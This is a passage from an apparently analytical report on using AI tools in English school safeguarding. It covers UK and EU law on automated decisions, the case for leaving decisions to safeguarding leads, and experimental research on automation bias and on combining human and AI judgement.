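The ICO also gives an example in which human involvement is meaningful even though the case starts with an automated flag. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. By the same reasoning, a DSL may act on a monitoring alert without making her response an automated decision, provided she examines what lies behind the alert. The law is more permissive here than the John Taylor trust's ban on AI influence.

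All of this comes from a draft that the ICO published for consultation on 31 March 2026. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. It must also produce a statutory code of practice on the subject. Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold &amp; Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). For now, schools have the wording of the Act and the draft, which gives a good indication of how the regulator interprets it.

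The Act also allows the Secretary of State to make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, defining what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. A future government could use this power to tighten the test for decisions about children or relax it for busy public services. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations have implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

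### When a score is itself the decision

The legal test becomes harder to apply when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice considered this situation in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that any decision was the lender's.

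The court disagreed. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the calculation.

A school could face a similar gap. Suppose a supplier's software labels Callum's case "low concern", and the school closes nearly every case with that label. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the label itself might count as the decision, and the supplier might be responsible for it. That would be hard to reconcile with terms like Ambertrace Labs', which leave all responsibility for safeguarding with the customer.

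The judgment does not bind UK courts, because the EU court delivered it after the UK had left the EU's legal system. UK courts may still take it into account, but it interprets the EU version of Article 22, and Parliament has since replaced the UK equivalent. The ICO also takes a slightly different view of when the automated decision happens. In an example from *What is ADM?*, a risk score is profiling, and the automated decision comes when someone bases a premium on the score without meaningful human involvement. On that view, a school that follows a supplier's label without thinking makes the automated decision, not the supplier. Either way, human involvement does not become meaningful just because the label and the final click come from different organisations.

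### EU law and the rules for social workers

The EU's AI Act deals with automation bias more directly than any other law. Article 14 requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This goes further than the UK test because it requires suppliers to plan for reviewers' habits.

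The high-risk uses in education are limited to AI used to decide admissions, evaluate learning, assess what level of education someone should receive or monitor tests for cheating. Flagging a child who may be at risk at home is not on that list. Software used to decide who can have essential public services falls under a different heading, which might include some tools used in social care.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. An English school does not have to follow the Act, but it may still benefit if its supplier also sells to schools in the EU and builds one product for both markets.

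Social workers are individually accountable to their regulator, Social Work England, which requires them to use information from a range of sources when they analyse risk and make professional decisions. A social worker may read an AI summary of Callum's case, but should not rely on it alone. She could lose her registration if her practice fell far enough below the regulator's standards. DSLs have no professional register, so it is mostly up to the school to notice if a DSL stops exercising her own judgement.

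### A twenty-second approval

Suppose the school's recording system includes an AI tool that reads Callum's file and recommends "no further action". The DSL opens the recommendation and clicks "approve" twenty seconds later.

Under KCSIE, the right person has made the decision. But her reasons should also be on record, and a later reader would learn nothing about Callum from "the system recommended it".

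The first two conditions in data protection law are probably met, because the tool analysed Callum's information and produced a conclusion that could deprive him of help. Whether the decision was solely automated depends on what the DSL did. She had the authority to reject the advice, and she acted before it took effect. But at an ordinary reading speed she could have read about eighty words in twenty seconds, enough for the recommendation and perhaps one entry in the file. If that was all she knew about the case, it is hard to see how she took into account the nine late marks, the separation and what Callum said about breakfast.

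The ICO does not set a minimum time, and twenty seconds does not prove that the DSL failed to use her own judgement. She may have spent the previous afternoon reading the file, talking to Callum and ringing his sister's school. If she had already concluded that the family needed no further help, a quick click would only record a judgement she had reached properly. The system's log would look the same whether or not she had done that work, so the ICO's advice to record how the person was involved is especially important here.

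If the DSL's involvement was meaningful, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply, although the school must still use Callum's data fairly and keep it accurate. If it was not, the school has made a solely automated decision about a child, even if her name is on the record. Since that decision probably relied on information about his mother's health, it was unlawful unless the school can meet one of the strict conditions for sensitive data.

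She would be in a worse position if she approved forty such recommendations together after checking five. However carefully she checked those five, nobody would have reviewed the other thirty-five cases, and the ICO's draft rejects spot checks as a substitute for review.

If the tool had recommended a referral and she had approved it in twenty seconds, her involvement would have been just as limited. But a social worker would then have looked at the case and might have noticed a mistake. After a decision of "no further action", nobody else has to look at the case unless a new concern arises.

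## The arguments for and against reserving the decision to safeguarding staff

The law lets a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) take advice from software as long as she really makes the decision herself. A school that wants a stricter rule needs its own reasons. The usual argument for a stricter rule has five premises: the deciding facts are often missing from the record, mistakes in either direction are grave, someone must answer for the decision, families must be able to question it, and a person's approval of a machine's decision is not enough. *AI and safeguarding*, a short guidance page by the consultant D'Agostino, reduces most of this to the slogan "AI assists. People decide." There is a serious objection to each premise, and the argument as a whole must also account for decades of research on the quality of trained people's judgements when they work without a tool.

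### The facts that are not in the record

Software can only use what somebody has recorded. Callum's file does not contain the look on his face when a teacher mentions his mother, or what he might say to the one adult at school he trusts.

Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, measured a similar gap in data on 2,000 child protection cases from Washington State. Caseworkers had filled in a structured risk assessment for each family and also written notes. Where the notes explicitly described an unsafe home, the assessment recorded no risk on that point in 31.5% of cases. For families without basic resources, the figure was 22.6%. The assessments were not necessarily wrong, since a caseworker might record past abuse in the assessment and explain in the notes that the mother had since made the child safe. But a program that used only the scores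 would miss that explanation.

The objection to reserving the decision to safeguarding staff is that a person can be told the deciding fact and still dismiss it. Munro (1999), in *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, analysed 45 reports of British child abuse inquiries published between 1973 and 1994. Ten cases included a discussion of what the children had told social workers. In seven, the children denied abuse or went along with their parents' explanation, and the social workers believed them all. The inquiries later concluded that six of those seven children had not told the truth. The other three children truthfully said that they were being abused, but the social workers did not believe them.

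Ten cases is a very small sample, and all of them come from inquiries into things that had gone badly wrong. They still weaken the premise where it seems strongest, because a conversation with a trusted adult helps Callum only if she is willing to change her mind.

### Grave mistakes in both directions

Most of the inquiries that Munro studied followed a child's death, but two, in Cleveland and Orkney, followed the removal of large numbers of children from their homes over suspected sexual abuse. A DSL cannot remove a child, but she too can do harm by waiting or by acting. If she wrongly decides to wait, Callum may go on looking after his sister alone, and if she makes a needless referral, his mother may tell him to say nothing at school again.

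If safeguarding mistakes are serious, children have a strong interest in whichever method makes fewer of them. That method might be software, so the seriousness of mistakes isn't enough to show that a person should decide.

Identifying children at high risk is hard by any method, because there are few of them. Munro cites a 1988 estimate that screening 10,000 children in the general population, using the risk factors known at the time, would correctly identify 33 high-risk cases, miss 7 and wrongly label 1,195 families. About one in 37 flagged families would be high risk. Such a screen might help staff decide where to look first, but it would be a very poor way to decide which families to investigate.

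People must also decide how many families social workers should wrongly investigate to find one more child at risk, because no prediction can settle that. They don't need to decide it again for every child, and the safeguarding partners already decide part of it when they write the local threshold document. The seriousness of mistakes is therefore a better argument for human control of the threshold than for human control of every decision.

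### Someone has to answer for the decision

A designated safeguarding lead (DSL) can explain her decisions to governors, apologise to a family and lose her job, none of which software can meaningfully do. But a school can hold her accountable for a decision without giving her much control over it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over what it did.

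One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made errors, but the control room's designers had made those errors much more likely, and managers had put off repairs.

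The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a closer parallel to a DSL's position. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Suppose software gives a DSL a summary that omits what Callum said about breakfast, with a button to approve "no further action". If the supplier's terms make her responsible for checking the summary, the omission formally counts as her failure rather than the software's.

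Sometimes people blame the manufacturer or the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability or schools.

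Blame can also make later decisions worse. Munro, in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, argues that when organisations punish errors, workers hide them. A DSL who expects to be blamed for a tool's mistakes has a reason to keep quiet about them, and perhaps to refer every child the tool flags. The argument from accountability is sound if the DSL has the time, information and authority to disagree with the software, but otherwise reserving the decision to the DSL mostly protects the supplier.

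### Whether families can question it

Callum's mother can ask the DSL why she made a referral, tell her that she has the facts wrong and perhaps change her mind, none of which she can do with a number from an AI tool. But parents often struggle to question people too. In research by Corby, Millar and Young, cited by Munro, 31% of parents said that professionals had made inaccurate statements about them at case conferences and that they had felt unable to challenge these. Corby suggested that parents may think they are more likely to keep their children if they look compliant.

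A formula could even be easier to challenge than a DSL's hunch, because an agency can publish the items and their weights, and a parent can point out a specific false entry. If the DSL really makes the decision, the family also cannot use the special right to contest an automated decision and has to rely on other routes, such as the school's complaints procedure.

But a formula can also penalise parents who argue. When Saxena and colleagues modelled overall risk from the Washington assessments, the item with the highest odds ratio was the caseworker's rating of how well the main carer cooperated with the agency. A mother who disputes the facts may come across as uncooperative, and the rating then raises her assessed risk. She needs somebody who can hear her complaint and change the result. A human decision-maker makes that possible, though judging by the 31%, it probably won't happen unless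 the school works at it.

### Why approval may not be enough

If clicking "approve" counted as deciding, a school could adopt a strict rule reserving decisions to safeguarding staff without changing anything in practice. Elish reports that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that skills fade when automation takes over. A DSL who has approved 300 sensible recommendations may similarly be badly prepared to notice a wrong one.

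If people cannot be relied on to check advice, as this premise holds, then the rule that AI advises and people decide may be empty too. The school would have to either keep the AI's advice from the DSL or let whichever is more accurate, the AI or the DSL, decide alone.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make a related argument against professionals who say they use both methods. When a formula and a professional disagree about a case, nobody can follow both. A DSL who always defers to the tool adds nothing. If the tool is usually right when they disagree, a DSL who overrides it will, on average, make decisions worse. Her best defence is that she sometimes knows relevant facts that are missing from the record. Experiments can measure how often she uses that knowledge and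 how often automation bias stops her from using it.

### Formulas against professionals

Besides arguing from logic, Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies that compared human judgement with "mechanical" prediction, meaning a formula, table or program that always gives the same answer from the same data. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training and many other subjects. The human judges included psychologists, psychiatrists, parole boards and social workers.

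Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the difference was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the professionals. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information that the formula used and more. Their experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

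The earliest comparison, from 1928, covered 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. The researcher counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this simple count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

Many teachers will reply that Callum is a child and not a statistic. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works. Nobody would accept a surgeon who refused to say because every patient is unique. A DSL who chooses Family Help over a referral is also relying on a belief about what usually happens to children in Callum's position, though she hasn't put a number on it.

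This evidence is strong, but schools can easily misapply it. It concerns formulas that researchers had checked against outcomes, whereas DSLs in England have a flowchart and a local threshold document. A chatbot is not such a formula either, because it may answer the same question about a pupil differently on another day. A school that asks it about thresholds also usually has no record of how often it has been right.

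The research is also mainly about how people combine facts, not how they gather them. Grove and Meehl allow a formula to include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn". On their account, the DSL who gets Callum to talk is gathering information that the formula needs. If she is like the professionals in these studies, she is weaker at the next step, weighing what he said against everything else.

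### How well instruments predict maltreatment

Research within child protection has found that risk instruments have modest accuracy. Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge (2017), in *Predicting child maltreatment*, pooled 30 studies of 27 instruments, covering 87,329 people. The average AUC (area under the curve) was 0.681. This means that if one child who was later maltreated and one who was not were picked at random, an instrument would rank the maltreated child as higher risk about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

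Van der Put and colleagues found that actuarial instruments, which calculate risk by a fixed rule, did better than clinical ones, which leave more to the professional. This fits the wider research. A later review, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (2025), pooled 28 studies with 136,700 participants and found almost the same overall accuracy, 0.686. But in that review "structured clinical judgement" tools, which take a professional through a set list of factors and leave the final decision to that person, scored highest at 0.751. Actuarial tools scored 0.662, and checklists based on expert consensus scored 0.580.

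The evidence is too weak to declare either side the winner. The later review covered only seven structured judgement tools and four consensus tools, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the result. More importantly for schools, both reviews compared instruments only with each other, not with a professional working without one, so they don't show whether a DSL would do better alone.

A risk assessment may also work less well outside the place where it was developed. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* tested a risk assessment from California on 491 Dutch families and found an AUC of 0.693 for predicting later reports of maltreatment. About half of the assessment's items had no relationship with those reports. Reports are also an incomplete measure of maltreatment, because some children suffer harm that nobody reports.

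Still, the 2025 result is relevant to the case for reserving the decision to safeguarding staff, because the most accurate kind of tool in that review left the decision with a person and gave that person a structure for making it.

### How people go wrong without a tool

The most persistent criticism in the inquiry reports that Munro analysed was that professionals were slow to revise their first judgement of a family. One social worker investigated an allegation about a girl called Leanne White, found no grounds for concern, and then ignored allegations from two other sets of neighbours. Professionals could be properly sceptical, but mostly about information that contradicted what they already thought.

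Sixteen of the 45 reports criticised a failure to use the family's history, and ten criticised a failure to notice a pattern of increasing risk. In eight cases, social workers had not looked at their own files, and in one of these cases they missed that the child was on the child protection register. Recent, vivid information from interviews drew attention away from old letters and reports.

Facts changed as they passed from person to person. Darryn Clarke's relatives told the police that they could not find him and feared his mother's boyfriend might injure him. By the time the message reached the duty social worker, it was about a little girl in danger of neglect at a particular address. Two-fifths of the inquiries found a serious communication error that nobody had caught in time.

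Agreement among professionals gives little assurance that they are right. Munro cites research by Birchall and Hallett in which people's assessments of the same written descriptions of child abuse cases differed widely, both within and between professions. Yet other researchers found a high level of consensus in real case conferences, including 120 in one study. Munro suspects that groups avoid dissent. If so, six people who agree about Callum at a meeting may have reached that view largely because the first speaker sounded certain. A formula would at least give identical records the same result, although that result could be wrong every time.

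These findings are limited because they are old, concern social workers more than schools, and come from inquiries held after a known tragedy. They cannot show how often professionals get it right. A quarter of the reports criticised nobody, and *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, which draws on the same 45 reports, stresses that a child's death does not prove anyone incompetent. Still, by Munro's count, 75% of the inquiries found that professional errors contributed significantly to the failure to see the risk and protect the child.

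Munro thinks risk instruments are too inaccurate to replace professional judgement, and wants staff to treat their intuitions as hypotheses to test. She would also redesign checklists to draw attention to what people tend to overlook, especially the old and dull parts of a file.

### The coroner's call for a single system

In *Georgia Scarff*, the Suffolk coroner (Stewart, 2026) reported on the death of a sixteen-year-old pupil in April 2024. Her mother had told the school about her anxiety, and the school had arranged counselling. But some staff were not familiar with the school's electronic safeguarding system or proficient in using it, so important information never reached her record. The coroner found that this did not cause her death, but he was concerned that the same problem could put another child's life at risk. He was also concerned that teachers who change schools have to learn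 a new system because there is no single standard one.

Lucas (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Coroner's call for standard safeguarding tool rejected*, that ministers had rejected the coroner's call for a standard system. The minister accepted that information sharing had to improve but said that a national system was not the solution. In an earlier letter to the same coroner about another death, the Department for Education (2025) wrote of the "critical importance of effective multi-agency communication".

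The record in this case lacked the relevant information, so a tool that searched it would have missed the same things people did. The case is therefore not evidence that AI would have read the record better. If anything, it supports the first premise of the argument for reservation. It also shows that reserving decisions for trained staff does little good if their colleagues don't know how to record what they have seen.

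### What better models would change

Some of the premises depend on how good the software is, and others hardly do.

| Premise | What a better model could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding facts are often not in the record | It could use free-text notes as well as scores | Somebody must find out what nobody has written down |
| Mistakes are grave in both directions | It could make fewer of them | People must choose how many false alarms to accept |
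| Someone must answer for the decision | Very little | A person or organisation must answer, however accurate the tool |
| Families must be able to question it | It could set out its reasons more clearly | Somebody with the power to change the outcome must listen |
| Approval is not enough | Fewer approvals would be mistaken | An unchecked approval still adds no judgement |

The premise about the record may weaken further than the table suggests, because if pupils confide in chatbots that a school provides, a tool could hold facts that no adult has heard. The premise about approval could become stronger, because a DSL whose software is wrong once in 500 cases gets almost no practice at spotting its mistakes.

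Accountability can change too, but through law and contracts rather than better models. A supplier could become answerable for its software's mistakes by accepting liability for them, but not just by making the software more accurate. A school that forbids AI decisions because the tools are unreliable should therefore expect to revisit its rule every year or so. Its reason would last much longer if it forbade them because families are owed a person who will listen and answer.

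### "Must not decide" and "must not inform"

None of this requires a school to keep AI away from the DSL altogether. A rule that AI must not decide still lets her consult the tool, as long as a person makes the judgement. A rule that AI must not inform the judgement goes further and requires her to make it without the tool's help, as John Taylor Multi Academy Trust's ban on AI influence seems to do.

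Suppose Callum's primary school sent on a 140-page file. On page 31, a neighbour reports that Callum, then six, and his baby sister were alone in the flat overnight. The DSL has two other urgent cases that afternoon and reads only the most recent entries. The inquiries found professionals overlooking this kind of evidence. A tool that showed her the entry, with its date and original wording, might lead her to make a referral instead of choosing Family Help. If AI tools were banned from informing the decision, she would have to find the entry herself. If she missed it, nobody would count that as a harm of the policy, because no log would record what the banned tool would have found.

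A reasonable argument for the wider ban is that the same tool might leave out page 31 or label Callum "low concern", and a DSL who trusted it might look no further. But she can check an old entry shown in its original words by turning to page 31, whereas relying on a label means accepting the tool's conclusion. A school that doubts its staff can resist such labels could switch them off and keep the search.

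## Experiments on how people use automated advice

A school that lets AI inform a safeguarding decision relies on the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) to notice when the AI is wrong. Psychologists studied this kind of checking long before language models existed, first in control rooms and cockpits and later in hospitals and public offices. In their experiments, people often miss a machine's mistakes. They also reject good advice, and some follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe.

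### Why it is hard to check a system that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a problem with automation in industrial plants and on flight decks. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging which decisions to accept.

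Attention is the first difficulty. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a DSL can repeatedly type "reviewed, no concerns" without taking in what they are reviewing.

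Reading case files is more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to a DSL. Rare errors are still a problem for her. If an AI tool leaves something important out of one summary in 200, and she reads ten summaries a week, she will see a faulty one about twice in a school year, with no indication of when to be more careful.

Checking also takes time. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. To check a summary of Callum's file properly, the DSL has to read the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. Under pressure, she is likely to check less and less of the summary.

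Advice can also change what a person looks for. A DSL who opens a file already labelled "low concern" may read it for reasons why the concern is low. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and attributed such errors mainly to attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report from this literature that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, and that it also occurs when people have just one task, such as reading a scan. Giving the DSL fewer competing tasks would therefore help, but it might not be enough to prevent the bias.

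### The flight simulator experiments

Much of the early evidence on automation bias came from simulated flying. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

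*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, examines whether people miss more events when they have an automated aid than when they have none. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka had warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

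There were 100 events. The aid was right about 88, said nothing about 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
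| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The students with the aid did better overall, but they missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. A school that judged a safeguarding tool by its overall accuracy could easily overlook this pattern, because the average result would improve while staff became worse at finding the children the tool had missed.

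The aid announced 94% of events, but the students thought it had announced only about 81%. They underestimated it and still relied on it when it announced nothing, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these results. Staff who read "AI can make mistakes" on a school's login screen get much the same warning as Skitka gave the students.

The experiment differs from school life. The students took part for course credit, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not they had noticed it. A DSL usually has hours to decide and knows that a real child is involved. She may also have much longer to get used to a tool than the students, who flew for little more than an hour.

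### Not looking, and looking but deferring

The same wrong decision can come from two failures, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting easily available evidence. In the strong form, the person sees the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

If a tool recommends "no further action" for Callum, a DSL who accepts this without opening his file shows the weak form. A DSL who reads what he said about making breakfast, feels uneasy, and decides the software must know better shows the strong form. More time and an easy link to the original note could help with the first failure but would do little about the second, because the DSL has already read the note. Some experiments on automated aids have also found a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people look at contradictory information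 but do not properly take it in.

Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that mistakes of this kind can fall outside the term "automation bias" when they result from an unreasonable workload set by an employer. So if a school gives its DSL forty AI summaries and one free hour, and mistakes follow, it should look first at how it has organised the work.

### Rejecting good advice and following convenient advice

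People also make the opposite mistake of discounting or rejecting correct automated advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets from the United States Military Academy at West Point. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have protected them against incorrect advice, but did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

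A DSL might therefore ignore a correct alert about Callum because the software has flagged so many essays about *Romeo and Juliet*. The school could then count her override as evidence of independent judgement, even though she was wrong.

A third possibility is selective adherence, where people follow automated advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. In one pair of experiments, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. They were not significantly more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a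 person made no significant difference.

This concerned teachers' performance, not children's safety, and a stereotype that affects one judgement may not affect another. But a school would find the pattern hard to detect. Suppose a DSL quickly accepts a "high concern" label for a boy from an estate she thinks is rough, but overrides the same label for a doctor's son. Her record would contain one acceptance and one override, which looks like normal discretion. A reviewer would have to compare many similar cases to see that she was being unfair. The inquiries that Munro analysed had found a related habit in professionals working without any tool.

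### Teachers who checked the wrong marks

The closest large experiment with school staff was about marking. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI system.

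When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points when it was labelled as coming from AI. That is a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%, though Goulas and colleagues report a larger effect of 22% from a regression analysis. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

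The teachers only had to count the correct answers, which took no subtle judgement. Yet even those who thought a colleague had proposed the mark left nearly half of the three-point error in place. Most of the effect came from seeing any suggestion, and the AI label added to it. A school that kept AI advice from its DSL would still have to consider the effect of a deputy saying "I'd call that low concern" before the DSL has read the file.

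On average, the teachers rated the AI less favourably than a human colleague, including on ability and fairness. Those who thought it more capable were more likely to leave its harsh mark unchanged. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to it most. Schools may also be most likely to put these teachers in charge of AI.

People may check errors in one direction less thoroughly than errors in the other, so a test of a safeguarding tool should count exaggerated concerns and false reassurance separately. There is less support for concluding that DSLs would accept an AI tool's exaggerated concerns and correct its false reassurance. A harsh mark and a "high concern" label are both unfavourable but otherwise have little in common. Teachers may think of strict marking as rigour, whereas a DSL with a full caseload might welcome a reason to close a file.

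In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says the researchers wanted to test the standard reassurance, "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Their experiment gives good reason to doubt it, at least as a blanket promise. The checking still had some value, because many teachers moved the mark towards the fair one, and without them the 5 would have stood.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

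The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task and on how good the tool is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that they could compare studies that measured performance in different ways.

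On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better still, but adding a person to an AI that outperformed people tended to reduce performance.

Most of the systems in that analysis were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, the combination again did worse (*g* = −0.35).

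A school that already has a DSL and is thinking of giving her an AI tool should look first at the comparison between people with and without AI, which is encouraging. A supplier who says its product is safe because a person checks the output is claiming that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The evidence for that claim is much less encouraging, especially where the AI is already better than the person.

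Schools rarely know whether staff or the tool are better at judging thresholds. The averages also don't show where the remaining mistakes fall. Staff using a tool can make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the cases it does not flag, as in Skitka's experiment.

In the 2026 analysis, results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by taking different parts of the task. An AI tool might find old entries in Callum's file while the DSL talks to him. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Results varied greatly between studies, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular school. AI agents did the searching and extracted the figures for the analysis, with only small human checks.

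An experiment with radiologists gives one explanation of why combinations of human and AI judgement disappoint. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, although the two partly reflected the same evidence.

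A DSL could make the same mistake with Callum. She reads the geography teacher's note and thinks he probably needs Family Help. The AI tool, given the same note, also suggests Family Help. She feels more sure, although she has no new information about him. A call to his sister's school would be more useful, because it could reveal a fact that neither she nor the tool has.

### What a written case leaves out

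No published experiment appears to have given DSLs written child protection cases, with and without AI advice, and measured how often they noticed that the advice was wrong. Comparable experiments with social workers are also hard to find. Researchers have tested a predictive model on lawyers and judges who handle foster care cases, but these professionals make decisions at a much later stage, in court, and have different duties from DSLs.

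Researchers can produce good written cases for experiments. *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers' complex decision-making* describes how principal social workers in England helped to write four cases, each 22 to 32 sentences long and fitting on one side of A4, for research on decisions about adults. That research did not involve AI. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* uses real records of children. Experienced and inexperienced evaluators judged the records with and without AI suggestions, after the researchers had removed identifying details and any text that defined the diagnostic labels.

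Such a design can show cause and effect. If researchers decide at random who sees the advice, and everyone reads the same cases, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the advice. Researchers can also ask people for a judgement before and after they see the advice, to measure how much their judgement changed. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this in *AI adoption by human experts*, with 372 Danish doctors and written cases of urinary tract infections.

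But the experiment uses a written case, so the DSL cannot sit down with Callum and wait for him to say more. Being able to do that may be her greatest advantage over the software. She also can't ring the primary school or ask her deputy what she has overlooked, and no child will go hungry if she gets it wrong.

It is difficult to know which way this distorts the results. Participants may check more carefully than usual because they know researchers are watching, or less carefully because the child is invented and they have lessons to prepare. Many experiments also include far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. In the Greek experiment, every suggested mark was wrong. People who often see errors have more chance to become suspicious, so on this point at least, the experiments may make human checking look better than it would be with a reliable tool.

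### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A rule requiring people to check automated advice may do harm if they check it badly. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight such policies require.

Green starts with automation bias, but the argument does not depend on it. People who use their discretion tend to use it in the wrong cases. Green writes that judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but usually in ways that make decisions worse. In experiments, people have also shown racial bias in how they used the advice. Human discretion can therefore add inconsistency and bias to a decision instead of correcting the algorithm's mistakes.

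A public body that requires a person to make every final decision can also cite that requirement when anyone asks whether the system is good enough. It may then introduce a tool whose own record would not have justified its use. The requirement makes the system look legitimate without providing the intended check, and the person who was supposed to notice errors becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

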